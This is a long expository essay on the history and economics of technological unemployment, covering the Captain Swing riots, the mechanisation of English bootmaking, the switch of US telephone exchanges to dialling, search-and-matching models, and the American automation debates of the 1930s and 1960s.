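Historians know more about the link between machines and unrest in the Captain Swing riots, named after a mythical leader. About 3,000 riots broke out in rural England between the summers of 1830 and 1832, according to a policy brief by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Farm labourers burned farmhouses, threatened landlords and, above all, destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from the stalk. Threshing by hand had been the main winter work in the countryside, and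 a machine driven by horses or water could do in weeks what had taken labourers months.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more riots and higher unemployment in places where farmers had adopted threshing machines. Because farmers might have bought machines in parishes that were already troubled, they used the share of heavy soil in each parish to test whether the machines caused the riots. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful. It should affect riots only through the machines, so more riots in parishes with heavy soil would be evidence that the machines were a cause. Caprettini and Voth conclude that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

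The argument fails if heavy soil led to riots in some other way. Wheat districts may have had less winter work, especially once spinning had gone, and labourers there might have rioted even without threshing machines. Two results make the machines a more credible cause. Labourers rioted less where they could find other work, and the machines' effect was stronger where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already impoverished them. Voth says in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) that the unrest resembled a wildfire, and the article adds that it was never only resistance to technology.

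The riots may also have slowed the adoption of new technology. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, found that adoption and patenting both slowed for decades in the areas where labourers had rioted.

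## Bootmakers and telephone operators: who bears the loss

Counts of hand-loom weavers do not show what became of the people who left the trade. An occupation can shrink because employers dismiss existing workers, the *incumbents*, or because young people, the potential *entrants*, take other work. The totals look the same either way, but a weaver of fifty with no other trade loses far more than a boy of fourteen who goes to work on the railway. Later censuses recorded each person's name, age, birthplace and occupation, so researchers can look for the same person in the census ten years on. Economic historians have done this for English bootmakers and American telephone operators.

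### English bootmaking, 1851 to 1911

In 1851 about 220,000 people in England made boots, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. A craftsman might cut the leather, shape it, stitch the upper, attach the sole and finish the boot. In 1852 Singer's sewing machine mechanised the stitching of uppers in the United States. Organised workers kept it out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858, and in at least one district thousands of bootmakers went on strike for more than a year. With the new technology a worker could make more than four times as much as by hand. Once stitching was quick, the other steps held up production, which gave employers a reason to mechanise them too.

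In 1911 the industry still employed about 213,000 people, but mechanisation had replaced some of its jobs with others, a change that the two totals don't show. For a doctoral thesis, the economic historian Hillary Vipond used machine learning and language-processing software to identify the task behind each job title in about 180 million entries from the British censuses of 1851 to 1911. A "binder" sewed uppers together by hand and a "sewing machinist" did so by machine, so a classification that puts both under bootmaking would miss the replacement of one by the other.

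By this count, 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, a net loss of only 8,000. About two-thirds of the jobs in the old occupations disappeared. The new jobs included machinists and riveters, as well as the foremen, clerks and wholesalers that larger firms needed.

In an early account of the research, Vipond suggested that cordwainers, the traditional shoemakers, probably became obsolete because firms divided the work into specialised steps, not because of any one invention. The 152,000 figure therefore counts jobs destroyed by the whole move to factory production, including the adoption of the sewing machine.

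The new jobs were also in different places. Artisanal jobs declined in every English county, and nearly every county lost about 90 per cent of its binders. Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half of the new jobs. The reinstatement effect almost made up for displacement in the industry as a whole, but a binder elsewhere in England who wanted to become a sewing machinist would probably have had to move.

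### Why few bootmakers lost their trade

Vipond then linked individuals from one census to the next and found that the change rarely displaced existing workers, particularly men. The artisanal trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

This result depends on linking the right people. Two men called John Smith could easily be mistaken for one, and a false link could make it look as though a bootmaker had changed trade. British censuses recorded birthplaces in detail, which helps to tell such men apart. Vipond also devised a way to judge the quality of the links without a set known to be correct, and the finding held under a range of linking rules.

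The slow pace of the change helps explain the result. The old trade lost two-thirds of its jobs over 60 years, an average fall of 1.8 per cent a year. If bootmakers worked from the age of 15 to 55 and their ages were evenly spread, 2.5 per cent of them would have retired each year, so the trade could have shrunk at that average rate without dismissing anyone and still taken on a few recruits. Some jobs, especially the binders', went much faster, so retirements could have absorbed a smaller share of those losses.

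Customers also still wanted some work done the old way, and older craftsmen were available to do it. In the abstract of the research on Marginal Revolution, Vipond says slow adoption and this continuing demand protected existing workers, while opportunities for newcomers vanished.

The census recorded occupations but not pay. A bootmaker of sixty who had kept his trade may have been earning much less than at forty, just as hand-loom weavers' earnings fell long before their numbers did. Censuses ten years apart could also miss a year or two without work. The entries also don't show whether the young men who went elsewhere earned more than they would have making boots. Vipond says they chose not to enter the trade, but a young man who wanted to be a shoemaker and found no opening would look the same in the records.

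### How telephone exchanges changed over to dialling

American telephone operators faced a much more sudden change, which Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced city by city in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920 about 4 per cent of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women in paid work were operators. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work grew harder to organise as the network expanded, because the tenth subscriber adds nine possible connections and the ten-thousandth adds 9,999. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls by dialling. AT&T, the dominant telephone company and largest US employer, expected the new system to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent.

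AT&T's engineers began recommending the machines in 1917. Dial service covered 32 per cent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but some manual exchanges remained until 1978. Across the country, the change took about as long as the mechanisation of bootmaking. In a smaller city, it took the few minutes technicians needed to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect the lines to the new equipment.

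AT&T kept no central list of these conversions, so Feigenbaum and Gross combined a 1937 company document with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. They analysed larger cities, which converted one exchange at a time, separately and found similar results.

Feigenbaum and Gross compare changes over time in cities that had converted to dial with changes in cities that had not yet converted. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939. Suppose that between the 1920 and 1930 censuses the share of young working women employed as operators had fallen from 4 to 2 per cent in Lawrence and risen from 4 to 4.5 per cent in Lowell. The estimated effect of the dial would be a fall of 2.5 percentage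 points. They make this comparison across the whole sample, and allow cities of different sizes to follow different trends because larger cities tended to convert earlier.

The comparison is valid only if Lawrence would have followed Lowell's path without the dial. In the decades before conversion, young women's employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups of cities. But managers may have automated where labour was scarce, which would also have made it easier for operators to find other work. When Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for forecasts of local job growth, their results did not change.

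The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a conversion and did not recover.

### The operators who lost their jobs

Most earlier research on linked censuses had followed only men, because most women took a new surname when they married and were hard to find in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's records using FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. They could follow about 27,500 operators for ten years, roughly one in six of those they looked for. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were less likely to appear in the trees.

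They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and then compared cities that had converted with cities that had not. The table gives the estimated effect of a conversion, in percentage points, on women who had been operators at the previous census.

| Ten years later | Aged 16–20 at first | Aged 21–25 at first | Aged 26 or over at first |
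|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In any work | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid tier of occupations, if still working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

For every 100 operators aged 26 or over, a conversion left about 14 fewer in the job ten years later and about 7 fewer in any work. About half of the older women it displaced had therefore left paid work. The effect on younger women's chances of working was smaller and less certain, and is hard to distinguish from zero under a stricter comparison.

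Former operators of all ages who were still working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry. Their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less than those they would have had without the conversion. That figure uses women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, so it misses pay cuts among women who kept the same job title. Few displaced operators found other jobs in telephone companies or at the private switchboards of hotels and large firms. Some, especially older women, moved away.

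The average losses look modest partly because most young women left the job within a few years anyway. Only 41 per cent of the women in the linked sample, including the comparison group, were working ten years later. The minority who had made a career of operating switchboards lost the most.

A census taken every ten years also misses the months right after a conversion. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor published a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, such as shops and offices, and 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

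### The young women who came after them

The loss of entry-level jobs affected far more women than were working as operators at any one time. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so an exchange with 100 operators might hire 40 women a year and 400 in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dial telephones may have removed a possible first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the women in the most affected generations.

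National census figures show that entry fell sharply. The number of telephone company operators dropped by only 16 per cent between 1930 and 1940, from 182,000 to 153,000, but the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to about 42,000. The number of other operators, most of them older, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Companies still needed experienced staff for long-distance calls and enquiries, which the dial did not handle.

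Yet young women were about as likely to work after a conversion as before. Conversion reduced the share of all young, white, American-born women who were operators by 0.66 percentage points. If none of the women who would have been operators had found other work, the share with jobs would have fallen by the same amount. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43. A fall of 0.66 is 1.6 standard errors from that estimate, so the data are evidence against it but do not quite rule it out by the usual statistical standards.

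The next table shows the change in each occupation's share of young women in work, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Office jobs paid about as much as switchboard jobs, and restaurant jobs paid less. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into both, and the typical pay of their occupations hardly changed. Those aged 16 to 20 went mostly into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 per cent. The youngest entrants therefore bore some of the loss, though much less than the incumbent operators.

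Feigenbaum and Gross count a woman as working if she was in the labour force and had an occupation. A woman looking for a job could apparently be counted too, if the census taker recorded her usual occupation. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that young women stayed in the labour force than that none of them spent time unemployed.

### Why employment recovered

Employment could have held up because young women accepted lower pay, as in Wicksell's argument. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for a fall in wages in the 1940 census, the first American census to ask about earnings. They compared young women in cities that had just converted with young women in cities about to convert, with older women and with men. They found no consistent drop, overall or in the occupations that young women had entered. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 10 per cent change in either direction.

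If the newcomers had taken jobs from other people, young, white, American-born women should have made up a growing share of typists or waitresses after a conversion, but their share did not grow. This test matters particularly for Black women, whom AT&T did not employ as operators until after 1940 and who could have lost other work to the newcomers.

The dial created few jobs for women. The technicians who maintained it were nearly all men, and young women's employment in other telephone company jobs did not grow. Telephone charges usually went up when a city converted, so the dial did not raise demand elsewhere by making service cheaper. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved businesses less than an hour and a half of staff time per telephone each year. The productivity effect on the rest of the local economy was therefore close to zero, as with the so-so technologies that Acemoglu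 and Restrepo describe. The numbers of electricians, car mechanics and lorry drivers did not change when a city converted, so other new technologies did not arrive at the same time.

The remaining explanation is new demand for the kind of worker the exchanges no longer hired. Secretarial work was spreading across the economy. The five industries with the most secretaries and typists employed 63 per cent of them in 1910 and 46 per cent in 1940. Doctors, for example, began to employ medical stenographers to take notes. After a conversion, most of a city's growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries there before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as the reinstatement effect, in which employers found new uses for people whom automation had made easier to hire.

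The evidence for this explanation covers only part of the recovery. Secretarial work replaced about a third of the lost operator jobs, and restaurant work more than half. The census data show no similar spread of restaurant work into new industries, perhaps because the categories were too broad to detect it. The case for new demand for waitresses rests mainly on ruling out other explanations, and the wage figures are too imprecise to rule out lower pay.

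Recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing. Factories there employed mostly men, so fewer local employers were likely to create office jobs for young women. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a conversion, and it fell more where the slump was worse. This fits the argument of Cesaratto and his co-authors that displaced workers find jobs only if spending grows fast enough, since firms with collapsing sales had little reason to hire typists, even when many were available.

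### Slow and sudden change

Bootmakers had about half a century to adjust, while telephone operators had one night. Fewer young people entered each trade, but only the incumbent operators suffered much measurable harm. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace of change was a big part of why incumbent bootmakers did not.

The operators' case shows that slow adoption protects workers only if it is slow where they live. The dial took sixty years to reach the whole United States, but that did not help an operator in Lawrence in December 1924. High turnover gave her little protection either. An exchange that stopped hiring two years before the changeover could have lost 64 per cent of its staff through ordinary departures, but it needed a fully staffed switchboard until the last night of manual service.

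The trades differed in more than pace. A bootmaker could go on selling handmade or repaired boots from his own workshop, but an operator usually had only one possible employer in town. A local operator's job also consisted almost entirely of the task the machine took over. The two methods also measure different things. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate what would have happened to operators without the dial, while Vipond's main finding is that few bootmakers left the trade, which would hold even if older bootmakers stayed because nobody else would hire them.

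Swedish ironworkers fared much as the operators did. Bengtsson and Poignant (2023), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, followed them through linked nineteenth-century censuses. Those displaced by industrial change were more likely than other ironworkers to leave the industry and to move to another part of the country, and they ended up in occupations that paid about 10 per cent less. Moving seems to have reduced the loss. The case of the British hand spinners, whose work Schneider has traced into the 1830s, suggests that even a change lasting decades hurts people when the demand for hand work vanishes and the new jobs are far away.

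### What a comparison of cities cannot show

Neither case shows what happened to unemployment nationally. Feigenbaum and Gross measure the difference between converted and unconverted cities, so their estimate excludes anything that affected both equally. It would be the same whether the spread of office work was creating jobs for young women everywhere or the Depression was destroying them everywhere.

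The comparison can also mislead if effects spread between cities. Suppose 100 operators lose their jobs and local firms hire 100 typists, but those typing jobs have moved from offices in dozens of unconverted cities. Employment in the converted city has not changed, and no other city has lost enough jobs to notice. The estimated effect would be about zero, although the country has lost 100 jobs. Nothing suggests that this happened on a large scale, and waitressing jobs have to be near the customers. But some displaced operators did move away, so part of the adjustment took place in the comparison cities.

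The change was also small. Conversion removed about 1.5 per cent of young women's jobs in a typical smaller city, while shops, offices and restaurants kept hiring and absorbed the women affected. A technology that reached most of those employers at once would leave workers with fewer alternatives. The cities hit hardest by the Depression come closest to this in the evidence, because employers across many industries stopped hiring at the same time, and young women's employment did fall there.

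## Unemployment or lower pay: the models and the American debates of the 1930s and 1960s

Local comparisons do not show whether automation has ever raised unemployment across a whole country, and most models of automation rule out such a rise by assuming that pay adjusts fully. Automation causes unemployment only when something interferes with that adjustment. A wage floor may stop pay from falling, workers may need time to find new jobs or lack the skills for them, or firms may not expect to sell more output.

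### What stops pay from adjusting

Suppose automation would lower the wage by 4 per cent at full employment, but a minimum wage keeps pay where it was. With a capital share of 0.4, a fixed stock of machines and a σ of 0.5, each one per cent cut in employment raises the value of the last worker's output by 0.8 per cent, so employers cut about 5 per cent of jobs. If σ is 2, each one per cent cut raises that value by only 0.2 per cent, and employers cut nearly 20 per cent. When machines can easily replace people, a smaller fall in pay is enough to reabsorb displaced workers, but a minimum wage that prevents that fall eliminates far more jobs.

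Wages can have a floor even without a minimum-wage law. Cords and Prettner (2018), in *Technological Unemployment Revisited*, describe two cases from earlier work by Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik. In one, a tax on all wages pays for social benefits. Automation raises skilled workers' pay, so benefits rise while unskilled pay stagnates, and some unskilled workers come to prefer benefits to a job.

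In the other case, workers put in less effort if they think their pay is unfair, and they judge fairness partly by what better-paid colleagues earn. Suppose the market-clearing wage is £10 an hour for unskilled workers and £20 for skilled ones, and unskilled workers consider a wage fair if it equals 80 per cent of the unskilled wage plus 20 per cent of the skilled wage, or £12. If automation changes the market-clearing wages to £9 and £25, the fair wage becomes £12.20. Employers who want full effort from unskilled workers must now pay them £3.20 above the market-clearing wage, up from £2, so they hire fewer of them.

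Flexible pay does not help workers whose skills are of no use elsewhere, since a weaver cannot become a mechanic by offering to work for less. Automation may also make employers choosier about whom they hire and workers choosier about which jobs they accept. *Automation, Globalization and Vanishing Jobs* (Faia, Laffitte and colleagues, 2020) finds evidence in 13 European countries that this choosiness can lengthen unemployment.

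Weak demand is the remaining obstacle. In *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (2021), Dosi, Pereira and colleagues simulate an economy in which individual firms and workers follow their own rules. New technology reduces the labour needed for existing goods, but it also creates industries whose more complex products take many people to make. The simulated economy never reaches full technological unemployment, because wages rise with productivity and workers can afford the new products. Dosi and his co-authors limit this result to economies with the labour institutions of the post-war decades, and do not extend it to the Industrial Revolution or the present.

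### Jobs that take time to find

Unemployment exists even where pay is flexible, because employers with vacancies and people without jobs need time to find each other. Economists describe this with the *search-and-matching* model, which Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed. Let *s* be the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal, which gives

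unemployment rate = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

If *s* is 2 per cent and *f* is 38 per cent, the unemployment rate is 5 per cent. If *f* drops to 23 per cent, the rate rises to 8 per cent, and the average job search lengthens from under three months to over four. *f* depends on how many vacancies employers post, and they post them only as long as the expected profit from filling one covers the cost of recruiting.

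Cords and Prettner model robots that do exactly the same work as low-skilled workers. More robots lower the price of what those workers produce, so employers earn less from hiring them and post fewer vacancies. Low-skilled workers' unemployment rate rises, and their pay falls because people who expect a longer job search are in a weaker bargaining position. Robots make high-skilled workers more valuable, so their unemployment falls and their pay rises.

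Low-skilled pay does not fall far enough to prevent the unemployment because employers and workers divide the difference between what the worker produces and what the worker would have without the job, including benefits and free time. Suppose a month's output sells for £2,000 and a month without the job is worth £1,400 to the worker, which leaves £600 to divide. If robots lower the price of the output by 10 per cent, only £400 is left, a third less, and hiring becomes much less attractive. If the value of being without a job and the cost of hiring also fell by 10 per cent, employers would post as many vacancies as before. Unemployment would not change, and workers would bear the whole loss in lower pay. The predicted rise in unemployment therefore depends on holding benefits and hiring costs fixed.

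In the published version of the study, Cords and Prettner (2022) fit the model to data from four countries. Robots destroy fewer low-skilled jobs than they create high-skilled jobs in Austria and Germany, but more in Australia and the United States. When workers in the model can acquire skills, robots raise total employment in all four countries.

### When faster progress raises unemployment

Steady technical progress affects unemployment in two opposite ways. An employer pays to recruit now and earns the profit later, so faster growth makes hiring more attractive. Suppose a new job brings in £1,000 of profit in its first year, and the employer discounts each later year by 15 per cent for interest and the chance that the job ends. The job is worth about £6,700 if the profit stays constant and £7,700 if it grows by 2 per cent a year. Economists call this the *capitalisation effect*. It occurs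 only if workers can use the new technology in their existing jobs.

If only newly created jobs can use it, existing jobs fall behind. Wages rise across the economy, the old job's output does not keep up, and eventually the employer closes it. This is *creative destruction*, a term that comes from Schumpeter. Pissarides and Vallanti (2004), in *Productivity Growth and Employment*, combine the two effects in one model. The number of years before a job becomes obsolete is

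ln(output ÷ reservation wage) / [(1 − share of progress that existing jobs can use) × growth rate],

where the reservation wage is the lowest pay a worker would accept, and both it and output refer to the day the job begins. The table assumes that a new worker's output, net of the cost of capital, is 25 per cent above the reservation wage.

| Share of progress that existing jobs can use | Years until obsolete, 2% growth | Years until obsolete, 4% growth |
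|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.96 | 279 | 139 |

Using data for the United States, Japan and twelve countries of the European Union, Pissarides and Vallanti estimated that when productivity growth speeds up, employment falls for the first year, then rises for several more. In their estimates, changes in productivity growth explain virtually all of the change in trend unemployment in the United States between 1965 and 1995. For their model to fit these estimates, existing jobs must be able to use at least 96% of technical progress, which leaves creative destruction almost no role in national unemployment. Even then, the model explains at most half of the estimated effect.

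By contrast, Michelacci and López-Salido (2004), in *Technology Shocks and Job Flows*, found that general improvements in technology increase both hiring and job destruction but reduce total employment, while cheaper or better equipment increases employment. They infer that general progress mainly benefits new jobs. Part of the disagreement may be about timing, because Pissarides and Vallanti also find that employment falls at first.

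Mortensen and Pissarides (1998), in *Technological Progress, Job Creation and Job Destruction*, showed that faster growth lowers unemployment if updating a job costs employers less than a critical amount, and raises it if updating costs more. The effect can therefore differ from one technology to another. For example, an employer can train a clerk to use a new version of a spreadsheet, but no training can update a switchboard operator's job once a dial exchange does the work.

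Overall productivity growth is also a poor measure of automation. A so-so technology that replaces many cashiers barely raises productivity, while a better seed raises productivity without replacing anyone. These studies are therefore good evidence that rapid growth and low unemployment tend to go together, but weak evidence about the effects of machines that take over tasks.

### Where lost work can hide

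A country can lose work without any rise in its unemployment rate. Suppose that 600 of a country's 1,000 adults work 40 hours a week and 30 are looking for a job. Automation then leads employers to want 5 per cent fewer hours of work at current pay. The table shows four ways the country might adjust.

| What happens | Unemployment rate (%) | Adults in work (%) | Average week (hours) | Change in hourly pay (%) |
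|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4.8 | 60 | 40 | – |
| 30 people lose their jobs and look for others | 9.5 | 57 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 people lose their jobs and stop looking | 5.0 | 57 | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone works two hours less | 4.8 | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| Pay falls until employers want the old hours | 4.8 | 60 | 40 | −4 |

The last row assumes a capital share of 0.4 and a σ of 0.5. Only the first kind of adjustment is technological unemployment in the usual sense, although workers lose about the same amount of income in the first three. Someone who retires at 55 because no employer will hire them is no longer counted in the unemployment rate.

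### Keynes and the American debate of the 1930s

The most famous essay on technological unemployment, Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), treats shorter hours as the solution. Keynes gave it as a talk in 1928 and expanded it in June 1930, after the slump had begun. He defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He distinguished this from the slump, which he blamed partly on a banking system that kept interest rates too high.

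Keynes was impressed that output per head in American factories had risen by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925. He thought farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of their usual human effort. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a century, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. People would then want less work, and what remained might be shared out in a fifteen-hour week.

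Keynes therefore called the maladjustment temporary, though he expected leisure to replace the lost work permanently. The essay does not explain how a dismissed worker would get a share of that leisure and an income to enjoy it.

The American economist Paul Douglas argued in 1930 that machines could not cause permanent unemployment, citing the optimists' point that when goods become cheaper, customers spend the savings elsewhere. But if customers save $100 and dismissed workers lose $100 in wages, total spending has not risen, so the argument gives no reason to expect those workers to find new jobs. In 1931 Alvin Hansen stressed institutional frictions, such as wages and prices that did not adjust.

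The evidence at the time could not settle how far machines were causing unemployment. In 1929 Isador Lubin surveyed more than 700 recently dismissed workers in Baltimore, Chicago and Worcester and documented how hard it was for them to find new jobs. From 1935 the Works Progress Administration, the federal agency that employed people on relief, ran a National Research Project to measure changes in output per worker, industry by industry. Such figures show how many fewer workers are needed to produce a given output, but not why the country was producing so little. In 1936 a House of Representatives report nonetheless called labour-saving devices the chief cause of growing unemployment.

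Unemployment changed far too abruptly for machines to have been the cause. It rose from about 3 per cent in 1929 to about 25 per cent in 1933, then fell to about 1 per cent in 1944. Output per worker does not rise and fall that quickly. The armed forces absorbed many people during the war, but civilian employment also rose by about eight million between 1939 and 1944. Once the government was buying enough output, employers hired people whom machines had supposedly made redundant.

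### Concrete plants in the Depression

Technology could still have made the slump worse in particular industries. Morin examined this possibility in American concrete plants in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*. Cheaper electricity encouraged these plants to replace manual work with electric machinery. One advertisement in a 1929 trade journal promised that a mixer would let one man do the work of six.

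A local boom can raise the price of electricity and the demand for concrete together, so simply comparing electricity prices with jobs would mislead. Morin needed price changes unrelated to the demand for concrete, and found them in how each state generated its power. Hydroelectric plants already captured 90 per cent of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal plants captured only about 25 per cent of the energy in coal, and engineers were steadily raising that figure. Electricity prices therefore fell faster in coal states such as New Jersey than in hydroelectric states such as California. Morin used each state's reliance on coal in 1927 to predict how far its electricity price would fall by 1937.

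Concrete suits this test because plants locate near their customers rather than near cheap power, since concrete is heavy and some of it hardens within hours. Morin transcribed handwritten census returns and followed 630 plants that operated in both 1929 and 1935 and averaged about 13 workers each.

Where electricity became cheaper, plants installed more electric horsepower per worker and produced more concrete per worker, and the labour share fell. They also cut their prices, but customers did not buy noticeably more concrete, so the plants employed fewer people. Morin attributes about 15 per cent of the fall in employment at these plants to cheaper electricity.

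The losses were concentrated in the counties where the Depression was deepest. In the less affected half of counties, cheaper electricity led plants to install more electric machinery, but Morin found no statistically detectable effect on employment. Likewise, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial telephones only in the cities that the Depression hit hardest. Morin thinks employers used the slump as an opportunity to reorganise, and treats the estimates as an upper limit on the effect electricity would have in normal times.

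Morin also estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.2 between electric machinery and manual tasks. This estimate is weaker evidence than the job losses because the statistical method ruled out values below 1 from the start and did not use the difference between coal and hydroelectric states to isolate cause and effect.

The study measures jobs in one industry, and builders who paid less for concrete may have spent the saving on something else. In a summary of the work, Morin (2016) calls it an open question whether the results apply to the whole economy. Most of the concrete labourers whom Morin could trace from 1930 to 1940 had changed occupation, many becoming salesmen, lorry drivers or farmers. In preliminary research on the 1920s, when the economy was growing, Morin found that workers displaced by electrical machinery moved to better-paid jobs.

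### Automation or weak demand in the 1960s

The argument revived when American unemployment stayed high after the mid-1950s. Walter Heller, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Robert Solow blamed weak demand and favoured a tax cut. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist, blamed automation, which he thought had shifted demand from less educated to better educated workers. If Killingsworth was right, extra spending would create a shortage of graduates while labourers stayed out of work.

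*Automation and the State*, an essay in the magazine *Commentary*, made a similar case, arguing that output had lately grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. It argued that sales in mature industries such as cars and steel were unlikely to grow enough to replace the lost jobs. Bessen's later work on saturated demand supports that view of individual industries, but it does not show that demand was saturated across the whole economy.

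In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. The New York Review of Books noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. They were Solow and the chairman, Howard Bowen. In his introduction to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), Bowen wrote that output per hour had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent in the previous 35 years, and that the labour force was about to grow by 1.9 per cent a year.

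With hours unchanged, output therefore had to grow by almost 5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. If it grew by 3.5 per cent, employers would need only about 0.5 per cent more workers each year, and the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.4 percentage points a year. Faster productivity growth can raise unemployment, but only if spending fails to keep pace, and a government can influence spending.

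The tax cut of 1964 was a rough test of the two explanations. Unemployment was 5.4 per cent early that year, about 5 per cent in August and, according to Conversable Economist (2014), 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966. It fell even though machines had not become less capable. The commission concluded that weak demand was the main cause of the general level of unemployment, while technology helped determine who lost their jobs.

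This is good evidence against the claim that automation had made several million people unemployable, though it is weakened by the fact that military spending and recruitment for the Vietnam War were also rising by 1966. Employers short of staff will also train people they would once have turned away, so a lack of skills can keep someone out of work in a weak economy but matter much less in a strong one. Killingsworth's better reply was that many poorly educated men had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed.

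The commission's report records heavy local job losses. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and farm machinery pushed many Black workers off the land and into cities where factory jobs were disappearing. Nearly 35 million Americans were poor in 1963, and about half of them lived in families whose breadwinner worked full time. Higher demand could make these breadwinners' jobs more secure without raising their pay enough. The commission therefore recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could find no others, as well as policies to support demand.

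### What a flat unemployment rate proves

The American unemployment rate was about 5 per cent in 1900, almost 11 per cent at the end of 1982 and about 3.5 per cent in early 2023. It has swung widely but has no upward trend. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year for a century, producing the same output then takes only 14 per cent of the original hours. If output had not grown to match, most workers would now have nothing to do. The record therefore refutes the idea that each wave of machinery permanently adds to the number of jobseekers.

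A flat unemployment rate is much weaker evidence of how far the demand for labour has fallen relative to the demand for machines. In the search model, unemployment has no trend if benefits and hiring costs rise in line with productivity, whatever happens to workers' share of income. Other changes can also offset automation's effect on unemployment. Jacobo (2022), in *Back to the Surplus*, builds a model in which automation lowers employment, wages and the labour share, while weaker support for workers raises employment but lowers wages further. Fitting it to the United States, Jacobo attributes the fall in unemployment since the early 1980s to weaker unions, lower minimum wages and less generous benefits, which reduced workers' bargaining power and more than offset the upward pressure from automation.

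Shorter hours absorbed a great deal of labour in the first half of the twentieth century. The average week in American manufacturing fell from nearly 60 hours in 1900 to about 40 by the late 1940s, and the same total hours can employ 50% more people at 40 hours a week than at 60. Hourly pay rose strongly, so workers probably chose much of the reduction, as Keynes expected. In the 1930s, however, governments also shortened the week to share out scarce jobs. A federal code of 1934 limited ready-mix concrete plants to 40 hours, although they still averaged 45 the next year. The factory week has changed little since the late 1940s, so shorter hours cannot have hidden much lost factory work since then.

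Withdrawal from the labour force matters more in the later period. About 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the mid-1950s, compared with about 89 per cent in the mid-2020s. In a recent year, about 3 in every 100 of these men were unemployed. Counting the additional 8 in every 100 now outside the labour force as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 3.5 per cent to about 11 per cent. That is an upper limit on hidden unemployment, because some of the 8 are studying, caring for children or too ill to work.

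Over the same decades, the share of women of that age in the labour force rose from about 40 to 78 per cent, and the share of all adults in work rose from about 57 to about 60 per cent. An economy that was running out of work could not have absorbed so many newcomers. The men's withdrawal is therefore better evidence of lasting losses for particular groups, mainly men without a degree, than of a general shortage of jobs. Machines are one possible cause of the withdrawal, along with imports, disability pensions, poor health and criminal records. To measure the effect of machines, economists have to compare places and occupations that automated at different speeds.

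## Computers, robots and the supply of new work since 1940

No statistical office counts tasks, so economists have to estimate whether new work has kept pace with automation. They have estimated the supply of new work from job titles, and the work lost to machines from patents, robot sales and the labour share.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their occupation in their own words, and its coders match each answer to an index of roughly 35,000 job titles. When coders repeatedly see an answer that fits no title, managers decide whether to add a new one. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index in the 1950 edition, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000.

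Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index to find titles that described new kinds of work. They excluded rewordings such as "Software applications developer", because "Software developer" was already listed. They estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that entered the index after 1940. The figure was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers.

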